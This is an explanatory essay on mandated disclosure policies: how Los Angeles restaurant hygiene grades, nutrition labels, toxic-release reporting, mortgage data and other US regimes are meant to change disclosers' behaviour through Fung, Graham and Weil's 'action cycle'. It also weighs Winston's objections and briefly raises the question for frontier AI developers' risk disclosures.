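# When mandated disclosure changes the behavior of those who must disclose

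## What is targeted transparency?

Targeted transparency is regulation in which a government requires companies or public bodies to publish standardized facts about what they sell or do, in the hope that people's reactions will push them to improve. In a well-known example, Los Angeles County, California, has required restaurants since January 1998 to display a card in their window showing the A, B or C grade from their latest routine hygiene inspection.

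According to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Grading and Posting Requirements for Retail Food Facilities*, an inspector starts every visit at 100 points and deducts a set number for each violation, depending on its risk to health. A restaurant that scores 90 or more gets an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C. Below 70, the card shows the score instead of a letter. The card stays up until the next routine inspection, and anyone who asks may read the full inspection report. In September 2026, a Thai restaurant in a shopping-mall food court scored 72, a C, according to LCCN's local news report *Los Cerritos Center Food Court Restaurant Closed for Sewage, Vermin Violations* (2026). Inspectors deducted 11 points for a sewage problem, 11 for vermin, and six for lesser violations such as food held at the wrong temperature.

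The restaurant is the discloser, the party that must publish the information and whose behavior the county wants to change. An inspector determines the grade, but the restaurant must display it in its window. The users are those who might act on the information, mostly people deciding where to eat. The county aimed to reduce food poisoning through competition among restaurants. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health* traces the rule to November 1997, when a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. The county was already inspecting and grading kitchens, and a month after the broadcast its supervisors voted unanimously to require restaurants to post their grades, over the opposition of the state restaurant association.

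The term "targeted transparency" comes from Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), which compares eighteen such policies. The book defines it as a legal duty to publish standardized, comparable facts about specific products or practices to a broad audience for a stated public purpose. The facts must concern an individual restaurant or factory, for example, rather than an industry average. The book's second chapter, *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, counts 133 such rules that US federal agencies adopted between 1996 and 2005. There was no overall plan, and legislators mostly turned to disclosure during a scandal or as a late compromise, without knowing that colleagues in other fields were doing the same.

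### Five design features

Every policy in the book sets out its purpose, who must disclose, the scope of the disclosure, how the information is structured and delivered, and how the rules are enforced. Lobbyists fight over these details because changing any one of them can deprive a law of most of its force, even if its title stays the same.

The purpose of targeted transparency is usually to close a gap between what the discloser knows and what everyone else knows. Governments ignore most such gaps. Fung and colleagues find that governments step in when a gap causes one of four problems: it exposes people to hidden risks (chemicals at a workplace), leaves them unable to judge an important service (errors in a hospital), conceals discrimination (a bank's refusal to lend in some neighborhoods) or shelters corruption (secret campaign money). The purpose also sets the standard for judging the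 policy later.

The law has to specify who must disclose. Often these are businesses, but they can also be schools, hospitals and water authorities. The law-review article *Targeted Transparency* (2022) extends the idea to laws that use disclosure to influence how government officials act. The choice of whom to cover is political. The American nutrition-label law of 1990 left out restaurants, although Americans were spending about half their food budgets there. The 1986 federal law that requires manufacturers to report their toxic pollution at first left out power plants and mines.

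The laws that carefully specify who must disclose information seldom specify who will use it. Most refer only to "the public". This allows new kinds of users to emerge without a change in the law, but it also means that the drafters may never have asked whether any particular reader could use the information. Sometimes an intermediary, such as an environmental group or a financial analyst, interprets the disclosures for users or acts on their behalf.

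Scope refers to which facts must be disclosed. Some laws require only figures the discloser already has, while others require it to gather new information. The pollution law made many companies measure and add up their toxic releases for the first time. Fung and colleagues note in passing that such a company may change its behavior because of what it has learned about itself, as well as because of outside pressure. Disclosure laws can therefore improve conduct even if no user looks at the information.

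Structure and vehicle refer to the units, timing and place of disclosure. Under the pollution law, a factory reports once a year how many pounds of each listed chemical it released into air, water or ground. It need not report how poisonous the chemical is or who was exposed to it, so readers can't judge the danger from the report alone. The law also let companies choose among estimating methods, and reported pollution sometimes dropped sharply when only the method had changed. Rollover ratings for new cars are much simpler. *Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes how regulators reduced the odds of a car tipping over to a rating of one to five stars. Such a rating counts as targeted transparency only if the underlying facts are available to those who want them. The Los Angeles card qualifies because the restaurant must produce the inspection report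 on request.

Finally, someone has to check that the disclosures are complete and accurate. This is easy in Los Angeles, where the county's own inspectors produce the grade. But most disclosers write their own reports, so the government needs a way to catch missing and false ones. Under American campaign-finance law, a person who knowingly and willfully breaks the disclosure rules can go to prison for up to five years. The pollution law carried a nominal fine of $25,000 per violation when the book appeared, but there was no systematic audit of the figures.

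### How it differs from other policy tools

Workplace safety illustrates the differences well, because American governments have used technical standards, financial incentives and disclosure to improve it. Massachusetts passed a factory law in 1886, the start of a long line of technical standards enforced by inspectors, such as requirements to put shields on machines and limits on dust. Workers' compensation, which Maryland introduced in a narrow form in 1902, works more like a tax. Employers pay into an insurance fund, and those with more injuries pay higher premiums. In 1983 the federal safety agency began requiring employers to tell workers about the hazardous chemicals around them.

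Fung and colleagues treat disclosure as a third form of intervention, beside standards and financial incentives, because the signal it gives disclosers is ambiguous and the pressure it creates can be political as well as commercial. An employer facing a technical standard knows exactly what it must do. An employer facing a premium based on injuries can choose how to reduce them and work out what each one costs. An employer that must disclose information has to wait and see how its workers react, then judge whether their reaction matters enough to respond to. The workers might complain, quit, ask for a different solvent, or do nothing, and the employer is also free to do nothing. As an example of political pressure, a neighborhood group may shame a bank that has lost no customers.

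Disclosure is a less precise tool than rules, taxes or subsidies. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes governments turning to it when those prove impractical, and gives the example of calorie counts on restaurant menus. A legislature would probably not set a legal limit on the calories in a restaurant meal.

In practice the tools overlap. The county gave the Thai restaurant with 72 points a C and also closed it for four days, which is conventional regulation. The closure ended when inspectors let the restaurant reopen, but the county's rules keep a grade card in place until the next routine inspection. If the kitchen is cleaner next year, it will not be obvious whether the grade or the closure caused the improvement.

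Three other practices also go by the name of transparency:

- Warnings. A US law of 1994 requires a notice about choking on packages of small balls, balloons and marbles. Experts have already weighed the evidence and the buyer gets the instruction. Targeted transparency supplies the facts and leaves the judgment to the user.
- Right-to-know laws. The US Freedom of Information Act opens existing government documents to anyone who asks, as a good in itself and with no particular risk in view. Fifteen years after its passage, 82 percent of requests came from businesses and 1 percent from individuals or public interest groups. Labels can mislead here: Congress passed the toxic pollution law as a right-to-know measure, but it has all the features of targeted transparency.
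- Voluntary disclosure. A firm may publish what it pleases in advertisements and reports. It chooses the facts, the units and the moment, and it may stop.

### Why firms keep bad news to themselves

In theory, voluntary disclosure should be enough, because of a process economists call "unraveling". Suppose three restaurants would score 95, 85 and 75 for cleanliness, and none of them posts its score. A diner who knows the range will assume that each is about average, an 85. The cleanest restaurant is better than that, so it posts its score. The diner now assumes that the other two average 80, so the restaurant with 85 posts as well. The diner can then infer that the last restaurant scored 75. If unraveling worked, a mandate would add paperwork but no information.

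Voluntary disclosure often does not work, and why it fails is one of the main theoretical questions in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. The weak point is that buyers must treat silence as bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. Players with good news disclosed it and those with bad news kept quiet, according to the abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*. As that headline indicates, buyers may give a silent seller too much credit, in which case sellers with bad news benefit from withholding it.

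The result hurts careful sellers too. If diners cannot see into the kitchen, a restaurant that spends money on cleaning it has trouble earning that money back, so it is tempted to spend less. A mandate requires every restaurant to disclose its cleanliness on the same scale, so the clean ones can compete on it. This argument shows only why disclosure might help. The research on human judgment that undermines unraveling also raises doubts about mandates. For instance, people who buy product warranties do not look up how often the product breaks, even where the figures are available.

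### Effect and effectiveness

Fung and colleagues distinguish between a disclosure policy having an effect and being effective. Their example is nutrition labels on packaged cookies, which Congress required in order to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. If shoppers ignore the label and keep choosing by price and taste, the policy has no effect and has failed. If they switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, or to cookies with less of both but eat so many that they end up no healthier, the label has had an effect but is not effective, because the change in behavior does not serve the purpose of the law. The policy is effective only if shoppers choose better cookies and their whole diet improves.

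In 1998, the first year of restaurant grading in Los Angeles, the county's director of public health said that the system had made food safer. The only evidence he could offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspection Grades Up for Eateries in County*, was that restaurants were getting higher grades. Higher grades are an effect of the system, but they don't prove that food is safer, because kitchens might be clean only on the day of the inspection. An official in neighboring Orange County suspected this of some owners. In his experience, they cared more about the score than about the violations and might slip back once the sticker was up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspections but No Grades for O.C. Eateries*. Improving the disclosed measure without improving the practice behind it is known as gaming. The official was defending his own county's decision not to post grades,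 so his account deserves some skepticism. It would take much better data than either man had to determine whether Los Angeles kitchens really got cleaner.

In the successful version of the cookie example, shoppers are healthier, and the book would call the policy effective even if no manufacturer had changed a recipe. That outcome is good for public health, but it isn't evidence that disclosure changes the behavior of those who must disclose. For that question, better-informed users are at most a means. A diner who passes over a restaurant graded C for the A next door protects herself, but the test is whether the C restaurant then changes what it does in its kitchen.

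The same test now applies to frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. New laws require them to publish information about the severe risks of those models and how they manage those risks. It is an open question who would react to these documents and whether the developers would care.

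## How is disclosure supposed to change what disclosers do?

A disclosure law does not tell a restaurant how to run its kitchen or a factory how to treat its waste, so any improvement has to come about indirectly. Fung and colleagues call the indirect route the "action cycle". Its fullest statement is the fourth chapter of *Full Disclosure*, which grew out of an article by Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies*. An earlier working paper, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), *The Political Economy of Transparency*, divides the cycle into six steps:

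1. A government adopts a disclosure policy.
2. The discloser publishes new information.
3. Users notice the information and work out what it means for them.
4. Users change what they do.
5. The discloser notices the change and works out what it means for its own interests.
6. The discloser changes its product or practice.

Restaurants in Los Angeles post their hygiene grades in the window. The idea is that a diner who sees a C will eat next door, and the owner will notice the empty tables, guess that the grade is the reason, and clean the kitchen. The grade leads to a cleaner kitchen only if all of these steps happen.

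A version of this cycle exists without any law. A food company that advertises a "healthy" snack tracks its sales and makes more or less of it. A mandate adds facts that the company would have left out, but shoppers still shop as they always have, and managers still look at the same sales reports. Fung and colleagues therefore begin with people's habits. They argue that a policy works only when the new information becomes "embedded" in users' decisions, meaning a routine part of how they choose, and users' reactions become embedded in the discloser's decisions in the same way.

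They base this on bounded rationality. People have little time, so they rely on rules of thumb and settle for a choice that is good enough. If a new fact takes effort to find, they will usually stick to their habits. Diners in Los Angeles are more likely to use the grade in the window than an online database with similar information, because the grade takes no effort to find.

### What users need

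Whether information becomes embedded in users' decisions depends on its value to them, its compatibility with the way they decide, and its comprehensibility.

Information has value when it helps people get something they already want. Restaurant grades do this in Los Angeles, because people don't want food from a filthy kitchen and can usually find another restaurant nearby. In a town with only one restaurant, the same grades would be much less useful, although a C might persuade a few people to eat at home. Similarly, information about chemical hazards can be very important to the workers who handle the chemicals but have little value in this sense, because many find it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical. People who think they already know enough about a product will ignore new facts about it.

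The benefit of using the information must also justify the effort of finding it. Home buyers will search newspapers and websites for school rankings because a house is a large purchase and they may live with the result for years, but few people would do as much research before buying lunch.

Compatibility concerns the format of the information and when and where people receive it. The fuel-economy sticker on a new car does well on all three because it is large, gives miles per gallon, and is on the car's window in the showroom, where buyers compare models. Hospital report cards do badly. The 2004 paper by Fung and colleagues cites surveys suggesting that most patients ignore them and rely on their doctors, families and friends. Many hospital stays are unplanned, and a patient's insurance may restrict the choice. Having the ratings in doctors' offices, where patients discuss their options,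 might help, but they generally weren't there.

Information can also arrive too late. A 1996 law made American water authorities report contaminants to their customers, but the figures could be as much as a year old. In the largest systems, the mixture of contaminants varies from week to week. Last year's results are little help to someone on chemotherapy who needs to know whether the tap water is safe today.

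Information is comprehensible when users can relate it to the decision they face. American employers must post a data sheet for each hazardous chemical at work, describing its dangers, precautions and emergency procedures. In one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. Their book reprints part of a seven-page sheet for a Teflon product.

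A regulator can make disclosed information much easier to understand, as it has with rollover ratings for new cars. A car with five stars has a chance of 10 percent or less of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash, while a car with one star has a chance of 40 percent or more. Buyers can tell that five stars are better than one without knowing these percentages.

A simple scale is not enough to make disclosure work. The US government's terrorism alerts, which the Bush administration introduced in early 2002, had five colors running from green for a low threat to red for a severe one. They confused people and soon became material for late-night comedians. Fung and colleagues give two reasons why the colors failed where the star ratings for cars succeeded. First, everyone can picture an overturned car, but a "terrorist threat" could mean a bomb in a shopping mall, a chemical attack, or suspicious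 talk in a distant country. Second, the stars apply to a particular car, which the buyer can refuse, while the colors referred to no particular attack and often to no particular place. The official advice was also vague. At the blue level, the public was to "be alert to suspicious activity", and at red, to "stay tuned to TV or radio". The second problem seems to me more a lack of value than a lack of clarity, because even someone who understood the alert perfectly would not have known what to do differently.

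A rating also lets officials make part of the judgment for users. This works when experts broadly agree, users want much the same thing and people trust whoever does the rating. Otherwise, it may be better to publish detailed data and leave the interpretation to intermediaries. Few mortgage applicants study statistics on bank lending, for example, but community groups have used them to build public cases against particular banks. But intermediaries also have their own aims. The 2004 paper by Fung and colleagues gives the example of a local environmental group that exaggerates the danger of a factory's emissions to attract members, so some residents move away unnecessarily.

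### What disclosers need

Users' reactions have to pass the same three tests before they influence the discloser.

A reaction matters to disclosers if it affects something they care about. For companies this is usually profit, market share or reputation, and for public agencies it is more often public trust and political support. Executives of listed companies watch investors closely because the share price affects how much it costs to raise money and often their own pay. A family that moves away from a polluting factory has protected itself but has probably not hurt the factory. Fung and colleagues think the company is more likely to respond to bad publicity, embarrassing demonstrations or unhappy employees. Managers also need the means to respond. A small food manufacturer may know that its customers want healthier products but be unable to afford to develop them.

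Compatibility requires the reaction to reach managers while they can still change their decision. Bank executives pay little day-to-day attention to patterns in their mortgage lending until they want to merge with another bank, when regulators consider how well the bank has served its local communities. A complaint from a community group can be very awkward then. The American law on plant closings is much less promising. It makes large employers give 60 days' notice of a closure or mass layoff, but they have usually made the decision long before that. Workers understand the notice immediately and care about it a great deal, but their reaction comes too late to save the plant. Timing can also be a problem for carmakers, because they often take three or four years to design a model.

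Finally, the discloser must be able to tell why users are reacting. Suppose shoppers read the nutrition label on a sugary cereal and stop buying it. The manufacturer sees only that sales have fallen, so it may blame a competitor's advertising and spend more on its own instead of cutting the sugar.

Disclosers can usually learn why people object from a complaint, but not from a lost sale. When a community group confronts a bank with the bank's own lending figures, the executives know what the objection is. This suggests that a few people who complain may change a discloser's behavior more than a larger number who quietly leave. But complaints can mislead. A chemical company that gets bad publicity may conclude that its neighbors want less pollution of every kind, when they are worried only about chemicals that cause cancer.

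### Change before anyone reacts

Disclosers sometimes improve before users have done anything. Fung and colleagues reported in 2004 that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their figures. Food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became mandatory. Weil and colleagues later pointed to similar early responses by water agencies.

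According to the action cycle, managers try to predict how customers, employees or investors will react, and act first to protect their market share or reputation. The 2004 paper compares this to deterrence under ordinary regulation, where a company may obey a rule without ever paying a fine. Because managers respond to the reactions they expect, a disclosure law could work very well even if no customers leave.

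This makes the account harder to test. Outsiders can't easily tell a company that cuts pollution because its managers fear a boycott from one that does so because its managers were shocked when they added up their own emissions, and only the first is an example of the action cycle. The early examples are also weaker evidence than they might appear, since companies that promised to cut pollution may not have followed through, and food companies may have been responding to a wider interest in healthy eating.

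### An example with numbers

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much is lost between one step and the next. It is not part of Fung, Graham and Weil's account.

A hypothetical swimming club has 1,000 customers and a faulty filter that would cost $10,000 to repair. A new law makes the club post the results of its water tests. 
Suppose 400 customers see the notice and 200 of them understand it. Of those 200, 120 have another pool they could use, and 30 of them switch. If the club earns a margin of $200 on each customer, it loses $6,000, which is less than the cost of the repair.

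Now suppose the law requires a large, simple sign at the entrance, so that 90 percent of customers see it and 90 percent of those understand it. With everything else unchanged, about 122 people leave and the club loses about $24,300, so the repair is clearly worthwhile. The third column below shows what happens if the sign is just as good but only 20 percent of the customers who understand it have another pool to go to.

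| | Poor notice | Clear sign | Clear sign, few other pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the notice | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Understand it | 200 | 810 | 810 |
| Have an alternative | 120 | 486 | 162 |
| Leave | 30 | about 122 | about 41 |
| Margin lost | $6,000 | $24,300 | $8,100 |
| Does the loss exceed the $10,000 repair? | No | Yes | No |

The repair pays for itself only if the club would otherwise lose at least 50 customers. Because there are few other pools nearby, even an excellent sign would not drive that many away.

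The arithmetic leaves out several things. The manager might repair the filter before the first notice goes up. A story in the local newspaper could put off new customers, who do not appear in the table, and a health inspector might close the pool whatever the customers do. The calculation also assumes that the manager knows why people left. Thirty departures might not stand out from the club's normal turnover, and the manager could then blame the new gym down the road.

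### When disclosers respond and the policy still fails

The club could also add extra chlorine on the morning of the test, which is cheaper than repairing the filter. The notice would improve and the customers would stay, but the water would be no cleaner for the rest of the month. According to Fung and colleagues, conflicting goals or misinterpretation can defeat a policy even after information has become embedded.

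This kind of gaming occurs when the discloser's goals conflict with those of the policy. A company that has to publish bad news may aim to look better as cheaply as possible. Schools that must publish test results may teach to the test, or even help pupils cheat. Hospitals and surgeons that must publish death rates may avoid the sickest patients. The temptation to game disclosure probably grows with the pressure on disclosers. Weil and colleagues warn that disclosure, like other high-stakes policies, may lead to attempts to weaken it politically or to bribe officials.

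Users' goals can also differ from policymakers'. Many shoppers used nutrition labels to lose weight rather than to avoid disease. Some cut calories without cutting saturated fat, which gave food companies a confusing signal about what to make. The consequences were much worse when state laws disclosed where convicted sex offenders lived. Legislators wanted residents to be able to take precautions, but some residents used the addresses to harass offenders or drive them from their homes, and in several extreme cases to murder them. This happened even though the information was valuable to those residents, easy to understand and available where they needed it.

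Disclosers do not have to share the policy's goals, as long as what they do in their own interest also serves the public purpose. A food company that cares only about profit may still remove saturated fat because its customers demand it. Sometimes the interests coincide from the start. Many large food companies, for example, came to support compulsory labels because they could charge more for products that the labels showed to be reasonably healthy.

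A worker who can't understand a chemical data sheet will probably do nothing, but someone who misinterprets information may act on it and push the discloser in the wrong direction. Journalists, for example, used the American pollution reports to name the "worst polluters" by weight of emissions, regardless of how dangerous those emissions were. The headlines encouraged companies to reduce the total weight rather than the risk to the public. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) notes that people also tend to overestimate dramatic risks such as shark attacks and underestimate familiar ones such as heart disease. Disclosers, in turn, can misjudge what the public cares about. A restaurant manager may concentrate on staff handwashing when customers are more worried about rodents.

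Fung and colleagues therefore describe embedding as necessary but not sufficient for an effective policy. The cycle stops if users ignore the information or the discloser ignores the users. Even if both respond, the policy can fail because one of them has misunderstood or wants something other than what the policy aims for. The bolder claim is that embedding is necessary, because it would be false if a disclosure law improved companies' conduct without any real or expected reaction from users.

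The account also depends on some of the policies having succeeded. Winston (2008), an economist at the Brookings Institution, reviewed the book in *The Efficacy of Information Policy* and calls the chapter on the action cycle its most important. But he finds no persuasive evidence that any of the policies the book discusses has been effective, and objects that it gives no quantitative basis for calling some of them successes. Even if Winston is right, the three tests could still help explain why disclosure fails. But the claim that passing them leads to success rests on the record of the eight policies from which the book draws its conclusions.

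## Do the original eight cases fit the account?

Fung and colleagues compared eight American disclosure regimes and found that the most effective had become embedded in the decisions of both users and disclosers. They chose these eight from the eighteen in their book because other researchers had already measured their results in some depth.

For each regime, they rated both kinds of embedding and predicted how well any change in behavior would serve the law's purpose. This "predicted link" is high when users want what the legislators wanted and neither side is likely to misread the information or game the system. The last column below gives their verdict.

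| Regime and year of law | Embedded in users' decisions | Embedded in disclosers' decisions | Predicted link to policy outcomes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance (1933, 1934) | High, with help from intermediaries | High | High | Highly effective |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades (1997) | High | High | Moderate to high | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending (1975) | Moderate to high, with help from intermediaries | Low in ordinary business, high around mergers | High | Highly effective |
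| Nutrition labels (1990) | High for some users, low for others | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Toxic releases (1986) | Low | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemicals (1983) | Low for workers, moderate for corporate buyers | Low for workers' reactions, moderate for buyers' | Moderate | Moderately effective |
| Patient safety in New York (1990) and Pennsylvania (1992) | Low | Low to moderate | Low | Ineffective |
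| Plant closings (1988) | Low | Low | High | Ineffective |

A regime is "highly effective" if most users and disclosers changed their behavior significantly in the intended direction, and "moderately effective" if a substantial share did, but with gaps or unintended consequences.

The cases at the top and bottom of the table fit the account well. Corporate finance and restaurant grades have high ratings for both users and disclosers, and plant closings have low ratings for both. Plant closings have a high predicted link despite the verdict because workers understand the notice and want what the legislators wanted, so the result would probably be good if workers could act on the notice. The cases in between are harder to fit to the account.

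### Mortgage lending and the power to block a merger

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which Congress expanded in 1989, is meant to reduce discrimination in lending. Banks and other lenders must report their mortgage applications and loans every year, broken down by area and by the applicants' race, gender and income.

The main users of the figures are community groups and federal regulators. A separate law, the Community Reinvestment Act, gives them leverage over a bank that wants to merge. Under that law, regulators use the figures to check whether the bank meets local credit needs. Fung and colleagues therefore give banks two ratings, one for ordinary business and one for the period around a merger.

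Some evidence suggests that banks responded. Bostic and colleagues (2002), whose study was among those behind the verdict, found that banks making more of their mortgages to people on low and moderate incomes were more likely to acquire another bank the following year. A bank at the 75th percentile for such lending was 0.8 percentage points more likely to do so than one at the 25th. Banks may have improved their lending to prepare for a merger, or regulators may have approved more mergers by banks that already had a good record.

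The number of home-purchase loans to minorities also grew quickly between 1993 and 2000, rising by 94 percent for black borrowers and 140 percent for Hispanic borrowers. Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies, which reported these figures, attributed part of the increase to government-backed mortgages.

The account fits less well with a finding by the economists Raphael Bostic and Brian Surette that most of the increase in lending to minorities came from lenders that the Community Reinvestment Act did not cover. Fear of losing a merger under that act can't explain why those lenders changed. Bostic and Surette credited fair-lending policies, a strong economy and low interest rates. Some banks also used the published data to find new markets in inner cities, which they could do without pressure from users.

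The mortgage case extends the account by showing that a few organized users can influence a discloser even if its customers ignore the information, as long as those users act when the discloser needs permission. But the case also weakens the argument for disclosure as a separate tool, because the threat came from the regulators' power over mergers, and regulators could have demanded the same figures in private. Publication also gave community groups a role, but it is unclear how much difference they made.

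### Data sheets that helped buyers more than workers

The chemical data sheets that workers struggled to understand were also often wrong. Kolp, Williams and Burtan examined 150 of them in 1995 and found that only 11 percent were fully accurate on health effects, first aid, protective measures and exposure limits. The sheets were also generally available only inside the workplace, so they were of little use to someone deciding whether to take a job there.

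In a survey of 160 workers by Phillips and colleagues (1999), three-quarters said they had changed their work habits, although only a third used the sheets at least half the time. A worker who starts wearing gloves may be safer, but this puts no pressure on the employer to buy a less dangerous solvent. A union can apply that pressure. According to Fung and colleagues, all the documented cases in which training and disclosure had an impact came from unionized workplaces, and more than 90 percent of private workplaces had no union.

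The sheets were more useful to companies that buy chemicals. In 1992, the government's audit office found that 30 percent of the employers it surveyed had switched to less hazardous chemicals. Fear of lawsuits from workers or customers may have been one reason. Manufacturers and their corporate customers found the sheets so convenient that some began to use them for harmless chemicals too.

The three tests explain this difference quite well. A company that buys chemicals regularly can compare suppliers, employ someone who understands the sheets, and save money by avoiding an accident. A manufacturer is also more likely to notice the loss of a corporate customer than the worries of a worker at another firm, and can ask the customer what was wrong.

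There is weaker evidence that disclosers changed because of users. An employer that switches to a safer chemical is a discloser, since it must inform its own workers, but it may have switched because of what it learned from the sheet itself. According to Fung and colleagues' summary of the research, none of the studies measured whether manufacturers went on to make safer products. The case is therefore stronger support for their account of who uses information than for the full action cycle.

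### Sixty days' notice

Notice of a plant closing usually comes too late for workers to save the plant, and there are few documented cases of an employer changing its mind.

But Congress mainly wanted to reduce the harm closures did to workers and their communities, not to prevent closures. The law could therefore have succeeded without changing any employer's decision, for example by helping workers find new jobs sooner. Some workers who received notice did move straight into new jobs, but the rest tended to stay unemployed longer than workers who had received no notice. People search less intensively while they still have a job, according to a 1997 study by the economists John Addison and McKinley Blackburn.

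A more basic problem was that employers often gave no notice. The government's audit office examined 1,974 closures and mass layoffs in 2001 that fell under the law, and estimated that employers had given notice in only 36 percent of them. A third of those notices were late. Only the workers could enforce the law, by suing. Employers could also avoid it legally. Winston gives the example of dismissing slightly less than a third of the workers at a site, which kept the layoff below the threshold. Firms with fewer than 100 employees, which then employed 35 percent of the workforce, were exempt.

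Fung and colleagues emphasize the timing, but in most of these cases the action cycle stopped before users had anything to react to. Their failure reflects weak enforcement as much as poor embedding, so it is a less useful test of the account than the table suggests.

### Toxic releases

The hardest case for the account is the law on toxic releases. Most home buyers, job seekers, shoppers and investors do not consider pollution figures when they make decisions, and environmental groups mostly did not build their strategies around them. Fung and colleagues therefore rate the figures' embedding in users' decisions as low. Yet companies' reported releases fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999, which one would not expect if embedding is necessary for a policy to be effective.

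Patient safety makes the problem worse. It has the same two embedding ratings as toxic releases, but Fung and colleagues call it ineffective, so embedding can't explain why one regime did better than the other. In the table, the two differ only in the predicted link, which is low for patient safety and low to moderate for toxic releases.

They explain the toxic case by saying that the figures mattered a great deal to Congress and federal regulators. Some officials had wanted stricter control of toxic chemicals for more than a decade but had lacked reliable data. They responded with tougher laws and rules, and enforcement officials used the figures too. Companies then cut their releases because they expected more regulation and more damage to their reputations, especially if those reputations were national.

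This is plausible, but it makes the low rating for users puzzling. In the same chapter, Fung and colleagues list regulators first among the primary users of the data. If they had included regulators in the rating, it would presumably have been at least moderate, and the case would fit the account.

However, including regulators would make the account harder to refute with counterexamples but much less useful for predicting which policies will fail. Some official nearly always reads the disclosures, so almost any improvement after a disclosure law could count as a success for the action cycle.

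Some companies may also have changed without any outside reaction. The law required chief executives to sign off on the pollution reports, and some said this made them pay attention to their companies' total pollution for the first time.

The moderate verdict is open to doubt. Graham and Miller (2001) found that reported releases fell by about 7 percent a year from 1988 to 1993, but by only 2 percent a year over the next five years. They also found that the amount of toxic waste increased while releases fell. Some of the reductions came only from new estimating methods, and others came from a switch to chemicals that were not necessarily less toxic. Reported releases clearly fell, but it is harder to tell how much the risk to the public did.

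### Problems with the comparison

Choosing regimes that other researchers have evaluated is reasonable because judging a policy requires evidence. But it may favor policies whose results are easy to count, and it left ten of the book's cases out of the comparison.

A more serious problem is that the eight regimes helped to shape the account they are being used to test. Fung and colleagues say in their preface that they began as skeptics, compared individual policies, and developed their framework as the research progressed. It would therefore be surprising if most of the eight didn't fit. New cases would be a much better test.

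The same people also rated both the conditions and the results. Someone who already knows that restaurant grading worked may rate diners' use of the grades more generously. The authors report no independent ratings to guard against this, and some of their own ratings would fit almost any result. For instance, they rate nutrition labels "high for some users; low for others", which is equally compatible with success or failure.

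It is not entirely clear where the verdicts came from. Fung and colleagues say they sorted the regimes by surveying the research on results. A few pages later, they describe what appears to be the column of verdicts as their overall prediction, derived from the ratings for users, disclosers and obstacles. If the verdicts are predictions, it is no surprise that they agree with the ratings, and the test is whether they agree with the studies.

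Fung and colleagues' evidence on patient safety doesn't match their rating very well. They class four studies as finding that the reporting of surgical deaths was effective and two as finding it moderately effective, although they also list seven studies that found no effect on behavior. In their text, they say that Pennsylvania's system may be ineffective and New York's moderately effective, but in their table they combine the two states and rate them ineffective. A separate entry for New York would have added another regime with low embedding and a moderate result.

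*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a critique of laws that require AI developers to disclose information about their training data, cites the book's eighteen cases as showing that disclosure often fails because of poor information and loopholes. This citation shows that the book is still influential, but it adds no new evidence about whether the three tests predict success.

A better test would use regimes that the book did not examine. One group of researchers would rate the conditions without knowing the results, and another would judge the results without knowing the ratings. The researchers would also need to compare each regime's disclosers with similar ones that faced no such law, because any improvement might have happened without it.

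### Winston's objections

Winston focuses on that last problem. He judges a law by whether it left consumers significantly better off than they would have been without it. He calls government information policies "weak solutions in search of a problem" and recommends leaving most alleged information problems alone.

Corporate finance is the most important example because it is the oldest regime in the table and Fung and colleagues rate it high throughout. They cite evidence that companies can raise money more cheaply in countries with stronger disclosure rules, and they argue that better information helps shareholders discipline managers. They rate the regime high even though they acknowledge that Enron and WorldCom manipulated the earnings they disclosed, and that investors and employees lost their savings as a result.

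Winston replies that average stock returns hardly changed after the 1933 law, perhaps because the New York Stock Exchange already required much of the same information. He adds that later rules did some harm. After regulators stopped companies in 2000 from giving important news to selected analysts before everyone else, small companies lost 17 percent of their analyst coverage and found it more expensive to raise money.

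The best answer to Winston on this point is that higher returns are the wrong measure, because the law was supposed to reduce hidden risks. An investor who faces less risk may be content with the same return or a lower one. Carol Simon, an economist both sides cite, found that returns on regional exchanges became less variable after the 1933 law. Winston accepts that this happened for some stocks but notes that riskier ones may have moved to markets where the law did not apply.

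The result is clearer for a later law. In 1964, Congress extended the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. In the period before the law passed, companies that would have to disclose for the first time earned excess returns of 13 percent, compared with 6 to 9 percent for companies that already met similar requirements. Investors apparently expected to benefit. Winston notes that the researchers could not rule out an equal loss to managers, in which case society might have gained nothing overall.

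That objection is fair if the question is whether the law increased total welfare. But if managers lost out because they could no longer enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, then disclosure changed how they ran their companies, as the action cycle predicts. A policy can therefore change disclosers considerably without passing Winston's test.

Winston's objection is stronger for nutrition labels. The share of calories Americans got from fat fell from 41.1 percent in 1977–78 to 33.6 percent in 1995, but they did not eat fewer calories overall. Low-fat products were already gaining market share before labels became compulsory. Winston thinks advertising may have done more than labels. Food companies could not advertise the health benefits of their products until the mid-1980s, and once they could, people ate more high-fiber cereal and less fat.

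Still, the labels seem to have had some effect, since sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labeling became mandatory. Manufacturers tended to add healthy ingredients to their main brands without removing the unhealthy ones, and to sell versions with less fat or salt as separate products. This gave shoppers who cared about nutrition more choice, but let everyone else go on buying the same food. "Moderately effective" may be a little generous, since Fung and colleagues themselves say the effect on public health is unclear.

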